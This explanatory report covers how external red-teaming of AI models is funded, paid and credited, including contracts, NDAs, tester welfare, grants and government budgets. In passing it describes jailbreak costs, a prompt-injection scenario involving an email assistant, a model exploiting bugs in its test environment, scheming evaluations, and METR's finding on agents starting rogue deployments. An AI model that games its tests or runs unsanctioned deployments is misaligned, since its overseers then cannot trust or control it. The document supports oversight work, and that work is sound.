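# Funding, pay and credit in external red-teaming of AI models

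## What external red-teaming is and who does it

External red-teaming is the search for flaws in an AI model by people who are not employees of the company that built it. During a test, they act like someone who wants the model to go wrong. People in the field call the companies that build these models labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs pay some testers a fee. Others rely on grants or public money, compete for prizes, or work unpaid.

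The most quoted definition comes from a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, and added that testers often work with the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same wording. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, uses nearly the same wording in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. But a good deal of testing goes on without the developer's help, and some of it without the developer's knowledge.

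### The basic terms

Suppose a newspaper puts a chatbot beside its daily crossword to give hints but not answers. The newspaper trains the bot to refuse requests for answers and adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a solution. Both measures are safeguards. A reader who gets the bot to print the answer to 14 across has found a jailbreak, which is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If the same trick works on nearly every clue, it is a universal jailbreak, which is a much bigger problem because one reader can post it for everyone else to use. With each new version of the bot, the newspaper publishes what AI labs call a system card, a document that describes how the bot was tested, who helped and what risks remain.

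Labs worry mainly about their models helping with biological, chemical and computer attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists the usual safeguards as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Another tester could set a different threshold, so "no universal jailbreak found" means little unless the reader knows the threshold and how hard the tester looked.

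In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its toolkit would need $58 to develop a universal jailbreak for the model Grok 4.5, meaning an attack that worked across every domain FAR.AI tested. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI does not call those two models secure, because it tried a representative set of attacks and a skilled attacker could do better than its automated tools.

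Testers also find faults that don't involve jailbreaks. External testers of the speech features in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which nobody had intended. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI then used that finding to build protections and automated tests.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and security tests

A capability evaluation measures how much harmful help a model could give without safeguards, while safeguard red-teaming tests whether the model still gives that help when the safeguards are on. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, capability tests generally come after the model has been trained to follow instructions and before the lab adds safeguards. Safeguard tests come next, and testers repeat them when the lab changes the safeguards, trains the model further or gives it a new tool. The Forum treats red-teaming as a method,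 like standard benchmarks and controlled trials with human subjects, so it can be used for either kind of test.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed, which can mislead readers of older documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in a passage reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, classed an outside group's early tests for "power-seeking abilities" as expert red-teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the word only for stress tests of particular safeguards, and lists independent evaluations and probing by subject experts as separate activities.

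SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological misuse, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, against 21.6% for the expert baseline. This score measures the model's capability, but not how much help an ordinary user would get, because SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer.

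The safeguard finding came from a variant that OpenAI had given SecureBio without its classifiers, the separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. This variant refused only 2.1% of a set of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the problem was a missing second layer of protection. Ordinary users could not have exploited it, but someone who jailbroke the classifiers could have.

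Ordinary security testing targets the lab's own computers. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a network to see whether an intruder could read customer records or steal the model itself. They look for faults in software, settings and passwords, and need not examine the model's answers. Security professionals use "red-teaming" for a wider exercise that also tests an organisation's people and procedures. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Some with a security background were unhappy with how the term had come to be used in AI. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one said; it was to tell the client that it needed a risk assessment. The objection is reasonable, because typing prompts at a finished model will not reveal that the lab has no one in charge of acting on the results.

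The three activities overlap when a model can act as well as produce text. For example, a stranger's message might steer an assistant that reads and answers a company's email into forwarding private files. The fault is in the model's behaviour, but the damage is the same as from a break-in, and how bad it gets depends on what the model can do. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) has a workable test for such cases. It counts a red-team scenario as a penetration-test finding when an attacker has a feasible way to influence the model and the resulting behaviour defeats one of the system's purposes.

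Capability testers also run into security problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, used a set of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model kept exploiting bugs in the test environment instead of solving the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) did not regard either number as a robust measurement.

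### Who the testers are

Labs recruit individual experts for their subject knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues mention law, medicine and regional politics among the subjects where a lab's own staff may miss things. OpenAI has kept a pool of such experts, its Red Teaming Network. For GPT-5, it also invited a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own and judge how much the model would help a novice. Under OpenAI's current terminology, that was probing rather than red-teaming.

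Some external red-teamers are commercial firms. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 and published its assessment after OpenAI had reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy. Nonprofits, which are funded largely by grants, often test the same things. For example, FAR.AI has a leaderboard that compares models from four labs under identical conditions.

Governments have their own testers, most prominently the UK's AI Security Institute. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute measures capabilities as well as safeguards. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the institute's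 alignment tests and for those of Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests whether models scheme against their developers.

University groups tend to study a general weakness and publish their findings. Ahmad and colleagues cite several such groups, including Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, whose 2023 paper showed that fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) can compromise its safety even when the user intends no harm. Such work may not identify a flaw that one lab can fix quickly, but it is valuable because every lab can read it.

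Bounty hunters respond to bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. In 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence used data from a public red-teaming event to set up a bounty programme for bias in algorithms. Other red-teamers are volunteers who publish on their own. In 2023 people began using social media to trade prompts that made chatbots misbehave, which they mostly called jailbreaking. Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski studied them that year and called the practice red-teaming "in the wild".

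Both nonprofits and companies can work inside a lab as external testers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, whose staff work inside the lab under an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, a nonprofit, and Goodfire, a company, among them. Apollo Research, also on the list, is sending a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

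### How the practice began

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Singh and colleagues identify precursors in the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The labs borrowed most directly from computer security, where the practice grew out of conflict. In the 1980s governments and the press portrayed hackers as criminals. During the 1990s some hackers began publishing flaws on open mailing lists to shame companies into fixing them, and by 1998 the US Senate was inviting members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on security.

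Two customs came out of this. One was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software flaws, issued a guide to it in 2017. The other was the bug bounty, which Google and Facebook had made a normal part of business by the early 2010s. Hackers who had once risked a lawsuit could now expect to be paid, though Singh and colleagues add that they were paid as gig workers, without job security.

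AI developers adopted red-teaming before chatbots were widely known. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and its testers looked for offensive and false output as well as security holes. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) dates the company's use of external testers to early 2022, when outside experts tested its image generator DALL·E 2. They found a type of request that got past the protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before deployment. In August 2022 Anthropic reported on a larger and less specialised effort, in which crowdworkers attacked its models and decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

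GPT-4, released in March 2023, made red-teaming by invited outside experts familiar. OpenAI asked them to concentrate on the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. In August 2023, red-teaming opened to the public at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI organised a contest on models from eight developers. Participants looked for 21 types of vulnerability, including factual errors and bias, and earned points as in a hacking competition.

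*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that a crowd of testers helps red-teamers see the whole "harm surface" of a system, which is their main goal, because a dozen experts with similar training will miss parts of it. Singh and colleagues are less enthusiastic about public red-teaming events. They argue that the public gets to test what companies have already built but has no say in what to build.

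### What a tester may receive

A tester can get payment, access, permission to publish, and credit from an arrangement. Payment may be a fee, a grant, a prize, or API credits, which let the tester use the lab's models for free. Access ranges from the public chatbot to unreleased models and internal records. Permission to publish depends on the contract, and usually on a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the tester to reveal specified information. Credit means the tester's name appears with the finding, for instance in a system card.

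External red-teamers can receive credit without full access or the right to publish their findings, as happened with GPT-4. One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. It could use several early versions of the model, but it could not fine-tune them and never had the version that OpenAI released. The only financial support METR mentions from the labs it worked with is compute credits. OpenAI named the center in the system card, but the team worked under an NDA and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found.

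Crediting testers without giving them the right to speak publicly can mislead the public, because a name in a system card lends the lab some of the tester's reputation regardless of how much the tester could check. This arrangement caused confusion about METR's role. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the organisation had to state that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude", and that its work had consisted of informal pilots that provided no meaningful oversight.

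METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were better in most respects. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR published a report under its own name, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Formally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

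Volunteers who post jailbreaks don't need anyone's permission and often receive no money. Experts with early access to a model may gain more from that access than from the fee, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives testers a head start in their own research or business. Government institutes have a public budget, but that does not guarantee them a model to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both labs to keep their newest models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them.

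## Hiring testers with the lab's money

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the lab gives them access. A lab that pays outside testers usually also picks them, chooses which versions of the model they see and reads their findings first. OpenAI has described its practice at some length, and several of its testers have told reporters about their hours and pay.

### Choosing the testers

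OpenAI hired about 50 outside academics and experts to test GPT-4. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times. They included teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, and most lived in the United States or Europe. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

The choice of testers limits what they can find. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, prompted GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. A team that spoke only English would have missed this.

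OpenAI then tried to replace one-off recruitment with a standing pool. OpenAI (2023) invited experts in 26 fields, from chemistry to child safety, to apply to its Red Teaming Network. It looked for people from varied backgrounds and countries who had proven expertise, spoke more than one language and had no conflicts of interest. Applicants didn't need experience with AI. Membership didn't guarantee work, because OpenAI would choose members for each project, and a member might contribute as little as five hours a year. The work came with an NDA, though members could still publish their other research.

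### Setting the question and giving access

Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, since they know how the lab built the model and have seen the early results. Ideally they attach a question to each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In law, for example, they might ask whether a new model invents more citations than the last one. The outside experts can then narrow the question or add others.

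Some instructions are very open. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early GPT-4, later published the email he had received. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* quotes the email's advice to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". A brief this loose lets testers find problems that nobody at the lab had thought of, though it sounds more like a brief for a product trial than for a safety test. When the lab wants results it can count and compare, it specifies the subjects, the kind of attacker to imagine and the form of the report.

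The lab also has to decide which version of the model to give testers. An early version without safeguards suits capability tests, but the results may be out of date by release. Testing the finished product shows how it behaves for users, but the public already has access by then. One GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News that they had worked through five or six versions in three months, checking particular functions in each.

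The software that testers use affects the results as well. With an API, the model's programming interface, a tester can run large batches of automated prompts. The ordinary chat window is slower but closer to what a customer sees. OpenAI has also built a tool that shows several of the model's answers side by side, with questions for the tester to answer.

Labs differ in how much time and freedom they give outside testers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked companies about testing before release. OpenAI reported that at least one outside evaluator had more than two weeks of continuous access to its model o3, with higher usage limits than the public had. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI reported giving more than three weeks of access with no limits, but it would not name its testers, so outsiders cannot check this with them. Elon Musk's company xAI said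 it had commissioned no such tests for the model in question.

### Receiving the results and using them

A tester for OpenAI usually submits the prompts and the model's answers, a category for each problem, a risk rating and notes on how they chose the rating. The lab's staff then compare each example with their existing rules for the model. Some examples plainly break a rule, but if no rule covers an example, the lab has to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. If outside testers and lab staff disagree about what is acceptable, the lab decides.

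The most lasting product of a red-teaming campaign is often an automated test. Testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps in the protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many similar prompts from some of theirs, and another GPT-4 program checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. OpenAI could repeat that test on later versions without rehiring the testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this approach because human red-teaming is expensive and smaller organisations may not be able to afford it at scale.

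Testers seldom learn exactly what their work changed, but they can sometimes see the effect. Lauren Kahn, who examined military uses of GPT-4, found its answers considerably safer by the end of the testing period, as did other security testers. Most of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News said OpenAI had listened and made changes. One said the staff running the process were very busy and had an endless amount of work.

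### What has changed since the network

OpenAI closed applications to the network on December 1, 2023, and said it might reopen them. It still runs red-teaming campaigns with outside experts, but much of what it has announced since then involves organisations whose work goes beyond looking for bad answers.

In one newer kind of engagement, outsiders check the lab's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few groups outside the big labs have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Any lab could cheaply publish the same information, which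 lets readers judge whether the lab took the advice seriously.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late for some of the worst risks. Labs use new models internally long before releasing them, so a model that works against its developers could do damage during that time. The model's safety also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by prompting the model.

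In September 2026 OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, the first author of the 2024 white paper, on what it wants from outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that it covers four areas of work. In the first, assessors examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the lab is managing a risk adequately, and check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff kept to the conditions. In another, they test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The new assessors may therefore also look for steps the lab failed to take, whereas the GPT-4 testers had mostly looked for unwanted behavior in the model.

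Two months later OpenAI brought in its embedded assessors. Some will spend months inside the lab, whereas a GPT-4 tester might have spent 10 hours on the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

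### What testers earn

OpenAI paid most of the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed about $100 an hour for work done in 2022. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours, which comes to between $1,000 and $4,000 a person. If OpenAI paid all 50 testers at that rate, the fees totaled between $50,000 and $200,000. OpenAI also promised payment in its 2023 call for members and its 2025 policy, but gave no rate in either.

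Fees by the hour or the project suit people who already have a salary. At the GPT-4 rate of $100 an hour, a network member who worked 5 to 10 hours in a year would have earned $500 to $1,000. A professor curious about the next model might accept that, but a freelancer who needs steady work probably couldn't, nor could someone whose employer forbids confidential outside jobs.

A lab that wants testers available for every release can keep a firm under contract. The firm can maintain its tools between projects and train staff to handle sensitive material. It can also meet the strict security conditions that OpenAI attaches to versions with fewer safeguards, which would be hard for an individual working from home. But a lab that relies only on firms is likely to lose testers like Gollo and Pakzad, who were valuable because they knew a place or a language, unless the firms recruit such people.

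API credits attract university laboratories and nonprofits that already have their salaries covered, because automated testing can use a lot of computing. OpenAI has a separate Researcher Access Program that gives out credits for such work. Credits don't help testers who need income. They also work only on the models of the lab that issued them, so a group that wants to compare two labs' models needs support from both or money from elsewhere.

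In November 2025 OpenAI set out a policy of offering payment to all assessors, either directly or by covering what they spend on using its models. Some decline because of their organisation's principles. OpenAI says that "no payment is ever contingent on the results." It had told the Future of Life Institute much the same about the private consultants it sometimes pays.

Any contract for testing should pay the same fee whether or not the tester reports a serious flaw. A clean report then earns no bonus, and testers don't have to exaggerate minor problems to get paid, as a bounty hunter might be tempted to do. But testers also get the same flat fee for a lazy search as for a thorough one. A lab that pays this way should ask how many hours the testers worked and what they tried, or it won't know how far to trust a report of no flaws.

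### What the lab gains and what it controls

A lab can hire testers quickly. It can book them for the few weeks before a release and, because they have signed an NDA, show them an unreleased model. It can also hire specialists whose expertise it would rarely use, which, according to a Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessment, saves it from keeping large permanent teams for every kind of risk. The report warns that people with both skill at testing models and deep knowledge of a field like biology remain scarce.

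The public also benefits from this, since a flaw found before release may never reach anyone. But the lab that pays also controls much of the process. OpenAI says that when it designs a campaign it decides, among other things, the scope of testing, who does the testing, which models they test and the format of the final reports. A lab could pay testers everything it promised and still steer them away from an awkward subject, perhaps unintentionally, because its staff write the first list of questions and tend to worry about problems they already know.

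OpenAI's answer is that outsiders help shape the questions. Ahmad and colleagues label their sample questions as illustrative and add that red-teamers should help write the questions. The 2026 document says that assessors should be able to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. METR's new agreement partly puts this into practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the lab's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run.

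The lab may also own what the tester produces. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the tester's "work product" is OpenAI's confidential information. The tester either keeps the right to use it for non-commercial research or gets that right back from OpenAI under licence. Either way, the tester needs approval before publishing. OpenAI justifies these terms by saying that good tests require it to share secret models and data.

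A lab's power not to rehire a tester is the hardest of its powers to check. OpenAI told applicants to its network that it would pick people according to their fit for each project and would favour new perspectives in later campaigns. Both policies are sensible, since a new tester will often find what the last one missed. But they also mean that a tester who wrote a harsh report and never heard from OpenAI again could not tell whether the lab had taken offence or wanted someone new. The rule on results doesn't help, because it covers only the present contract. A lab could reduce the problem by fixing the length of an engagement in advance, or by letting someone outside the product team decide on renewals.

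Turning down the fee removes only part of this dependence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit will take no payment, although OpenAI is covering the computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. The two intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the next assessment. Transluce has some protection because it can publish which requests OpenAI refused and take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has also adopted protocols on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods for its embedded assessors.

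### Testers with several clients

Haize Labs sells red-teaming. OpenAI paid it to work on GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer. Leonard Tang, its chief executive, told Sherwood News that the founders didn't trust the labs' assurances about safety and thought somebody had to test models "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". A firm that depends on fees from the labs it tests can't fully meet that standard, however honest its staff are.

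Having more than one client helps a tester stay independent. Suppose a firm earns equal amounts from four labs and one of them leaves after a damning report. The firm loses a quarter of its income but survives. If that lab had provided 80% of the income, the firm would probably have to dismiss most of its staff, and everyone there would know this while writing the report. A reader judging a tester's independence therefore needs to know each client's share of revenue as well as the number of clients. Sherwood News gives no such figures for Haize Labs.

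Even a tester that earns equal shares of its income from several labs is vulnerable, because so few labs build the most advanced models. Although these labs compete, none wants a reputation for unsafe products, so a tester known for embarrassing one may find the others wary too. But a firm that tests several labs can also become hard to drop. If it regularly reports on three of them, people will notice when the fourth stops hiring it. This only works when the public knows who the clients are, so confidential client lists remove much of the benefit.

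Contracts can make it harder to gain a second client. Under OpenAI's published terms, a tester may reuse its work product for research but not commercially. A firm that develops a set of tests during a job for OpenAI might therefore be unable to sell them to Anthropic, and would have to develop new ones or bring its own methods to both jobs. A firm that wants several clients should agree on reuse rights before it signs.

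Nonprofits that charge labs for testing are in much the same position as companies. They have no shareholders, but they still have to pay staff, and losing a large contract can close a nonprofit as easily as a company. They may, however, also receive grants. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field still lacks "sustainable funding models", and doubts that the field can grow to the necessary size without them.

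A lab may also consider buying the firm that tests it. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's help may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check the way it might count METR's work.

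### Working conditions

Red-teamers often have to read and view disturbing material and, unlike content moderators, they also have to produce it. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may spend hours writing to it as a racist would. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and collect red-teamers' reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done such work, wrote in the Boston Globe that it "takes a deep emotional toll".

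Red-teaming may be stressful even when testers know they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The volunteers knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text, the condition closest to using a chatbot. The experiment measured stress only at the time, so it can't show that months of red-teaming cause lasting illness.

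The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's early models, however, generally felt positive about the task. They could choose their own subjects, which may explain part of the difference. Someone hired to test protections against child abuse material can't switch to another subject when the work becomes distressing. Nobody has good figures for how many red-teamers suffer harm, and the rate surely varies with the subject and the hours.

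The employer matters too. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, some of them as outsourced workers. They found that the work took a psychological toll, that organisations gave it little recognition, and that managers reassigned work on pornographic content along gender lines. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience. Only two worked for independent red-teaming companies, so the study is better evidence about the job in general than about firms that sell testing.

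People who label data for AI companies can be paid far less to read similar material. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health* summarises a TIME investigation into workers at Sama, a contractor that helped build ChatGPT's content filters. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour and said they read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day. The GPT-4 testers earned at least fifty times as much per hour. Labelling is different work from red-teaming, but if a lab hands its more repetitive red-teaming to a contractor, those testers could end up with conditions closer to the Sama workers' than to the professors'.

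The law may eventually force labs to take more care of their testers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the standard American manual of mental disorders lists repeated exposure to traumatic material at work among the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Content moderators have relied on this criterion in lawsuits against their employers. Most large platforms now offer moderators psychological support and limit how much of the worst material they see.

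Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming can harm the people who do it, and recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Mental health support is hard to provide on short contracts. A tester hired for 20 hours normally gets no health benefits from the lab, and may start to sleep badly only after the job has ended. An NDA can add to the strain if testers think it forbids them to tell a partner or therapist what they saw. A lab can address both problems in the contract by agreeing to pay for counselling for some months after the work ends and stating that testers may discuss the work in confidence with a clinician.

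## Funding testers from grants, gifts, governments and pooled funds

A tester that takes no fee from the lab still has to pay its staff and computing bills. The money may come from a charitable foundation, a gift to a university, a government budget or a fund that several labs pay into. A tester funded this way doesn't have to please a single client, but someone still decides who gets the money and often what they study. Most of this funding also runs out after a few years.

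### Philanthropic grants

Some testers now raise large sums from donors. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments to the nonprofit in the six months to August 2026. METR plans to study what models can do on their own, assess risks at the labs, evaluate the systems that monitor AI agents and investigate incidents, among other projects.

METR takes no money from frontier labs or their employees. Its page on the donation site Every.org rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" also exclude money that a lab executive asks a charity to send.

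Transluce accepts donations from lab employees and publishes how much they give. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unconditional donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its 2025 revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The companies gave nothing. A donor whose savings are in Anthropic shares might still dislike a report that damages the company, and losing nearly a third of its income would hurt a nonprofit. METR's ban on such donations avoids that problem but turns away some of the people most likely to give money for AI safety.

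METR's donors have paid for work that no single lab had much reason to commission. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of testing one model before its release. A lab that hires testers for a product launch gains little from a study of its competitors' internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

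Some funders choose the subject of the tests, then select among designs that applicants propose. Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for better ways to measure what AI systems can do. It would consider new benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) only if they tested AI agents, and it wanted tasks relevant to catastrophic risks, such as automated AI research or advanced hacking.

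An earlier call of this kind paid for two benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, that the British and American government institutes later ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. That call is now on hiatus and the later one has closed to new applicants, so a team that formed to answer either would have to look elsewhere for its next grant.

The same donor can give both kinds of grant. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, and in October it gave $22.7 million for general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it chooses.

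A new nonprofit may have money for only a year or two. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to press for outside audits of AI labs. According to AllMind AI's summary of the article, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. At that rate, $7.5 million would last the full team about 14 months. Anyone planning a long assessment with a grant-funded tester has reason to ask when its grants end.

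FAR.AI charges the companies it works for "to avoid subsidizing private actors", according to its page *We are committed to transparency*, and gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. If a foundation pays for a test that a rich company wanted anyway, the company saves the money and the foundation has less for work that nobody else would fund. But charging companies makes the tester dependent on its clients again, which FAR.AI tries to limit with rules on independence.

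### Gifts to universities

In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft chose the recipients, which were already working on AI safety. Some are studying how attackers can manipulate AI systems, and others are studying how AI can help network defenders.

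Microsoft says it attached no conditions because it doesn't want to steer the research towards its own products or a fixed list of results. It hopes to reach expertise its own red team lacks, especially in particular languages and regions. Roya Pakzad's Farsi tests of GPT-4 exposed the same gap at OpenAI. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at IIT Madras in India, expects the programme to draw more attention to local risks in places with few resources.

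Because gift recipients need not test Microsoft's models, the company is also building a network of specialists who will take part directly in its red-teaming. Microsoft can choose both the people and the subjects for that work, so the findings are best treated like those of any other work done for a lab. A professor whose group has received a gift is freer, but anyone hoping for another gift has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

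Microsoft's announcement gives no amounts and promises no renewal. When a gift ends, the professor usually still has a university salary, but a research assistant or doctoral student hired with the money may lose theirs. Gifts therefore suit work that a group would do more slowly without them, but they are a poor way to keep a team ready to test every new model.

### Government budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so taxpayers fund it. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £240 million over the next four years, or £60 million a year. The department described this as enough to maintain current operations, although the annual budget would fall by about 9% even before inflation.

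The government changed course a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Treasury didn't say how it would divide the sum between years. If the institute spends it evenly over the three full financial years left in DSIT's plan, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

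Even the original £60 million, about $80 million at the October exchange rate, is more than METR raised in its six months of fundraising. The institute also has a planned budget to 2030, and few nonprofits know their funding that far ahead. But DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from programmes it judges to be underperforming. A new government could also prioritise different risks.

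When governments fund testing, officials choose the questions and do most of the testing themselves, but the institute also pays outsiders. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Applicants can propose work on subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, and the institute picks the winners. A £200,000 grant is useful to a university group but won't employ a team of specialists for long.

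### The AI Safety Fund

Labs can also pool money and let someone else distribute it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in October 2023 when they set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

At first, the labs paid for the AI Safety Fund but did not choose who received its grants. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, as the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The labs' own industry body therefore now picks people who test the labs' models. Nothing suggests that the Forum has favoured lenient testers, but the fund no longer has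 an independent administrator, which was its best protection against that suspicion.

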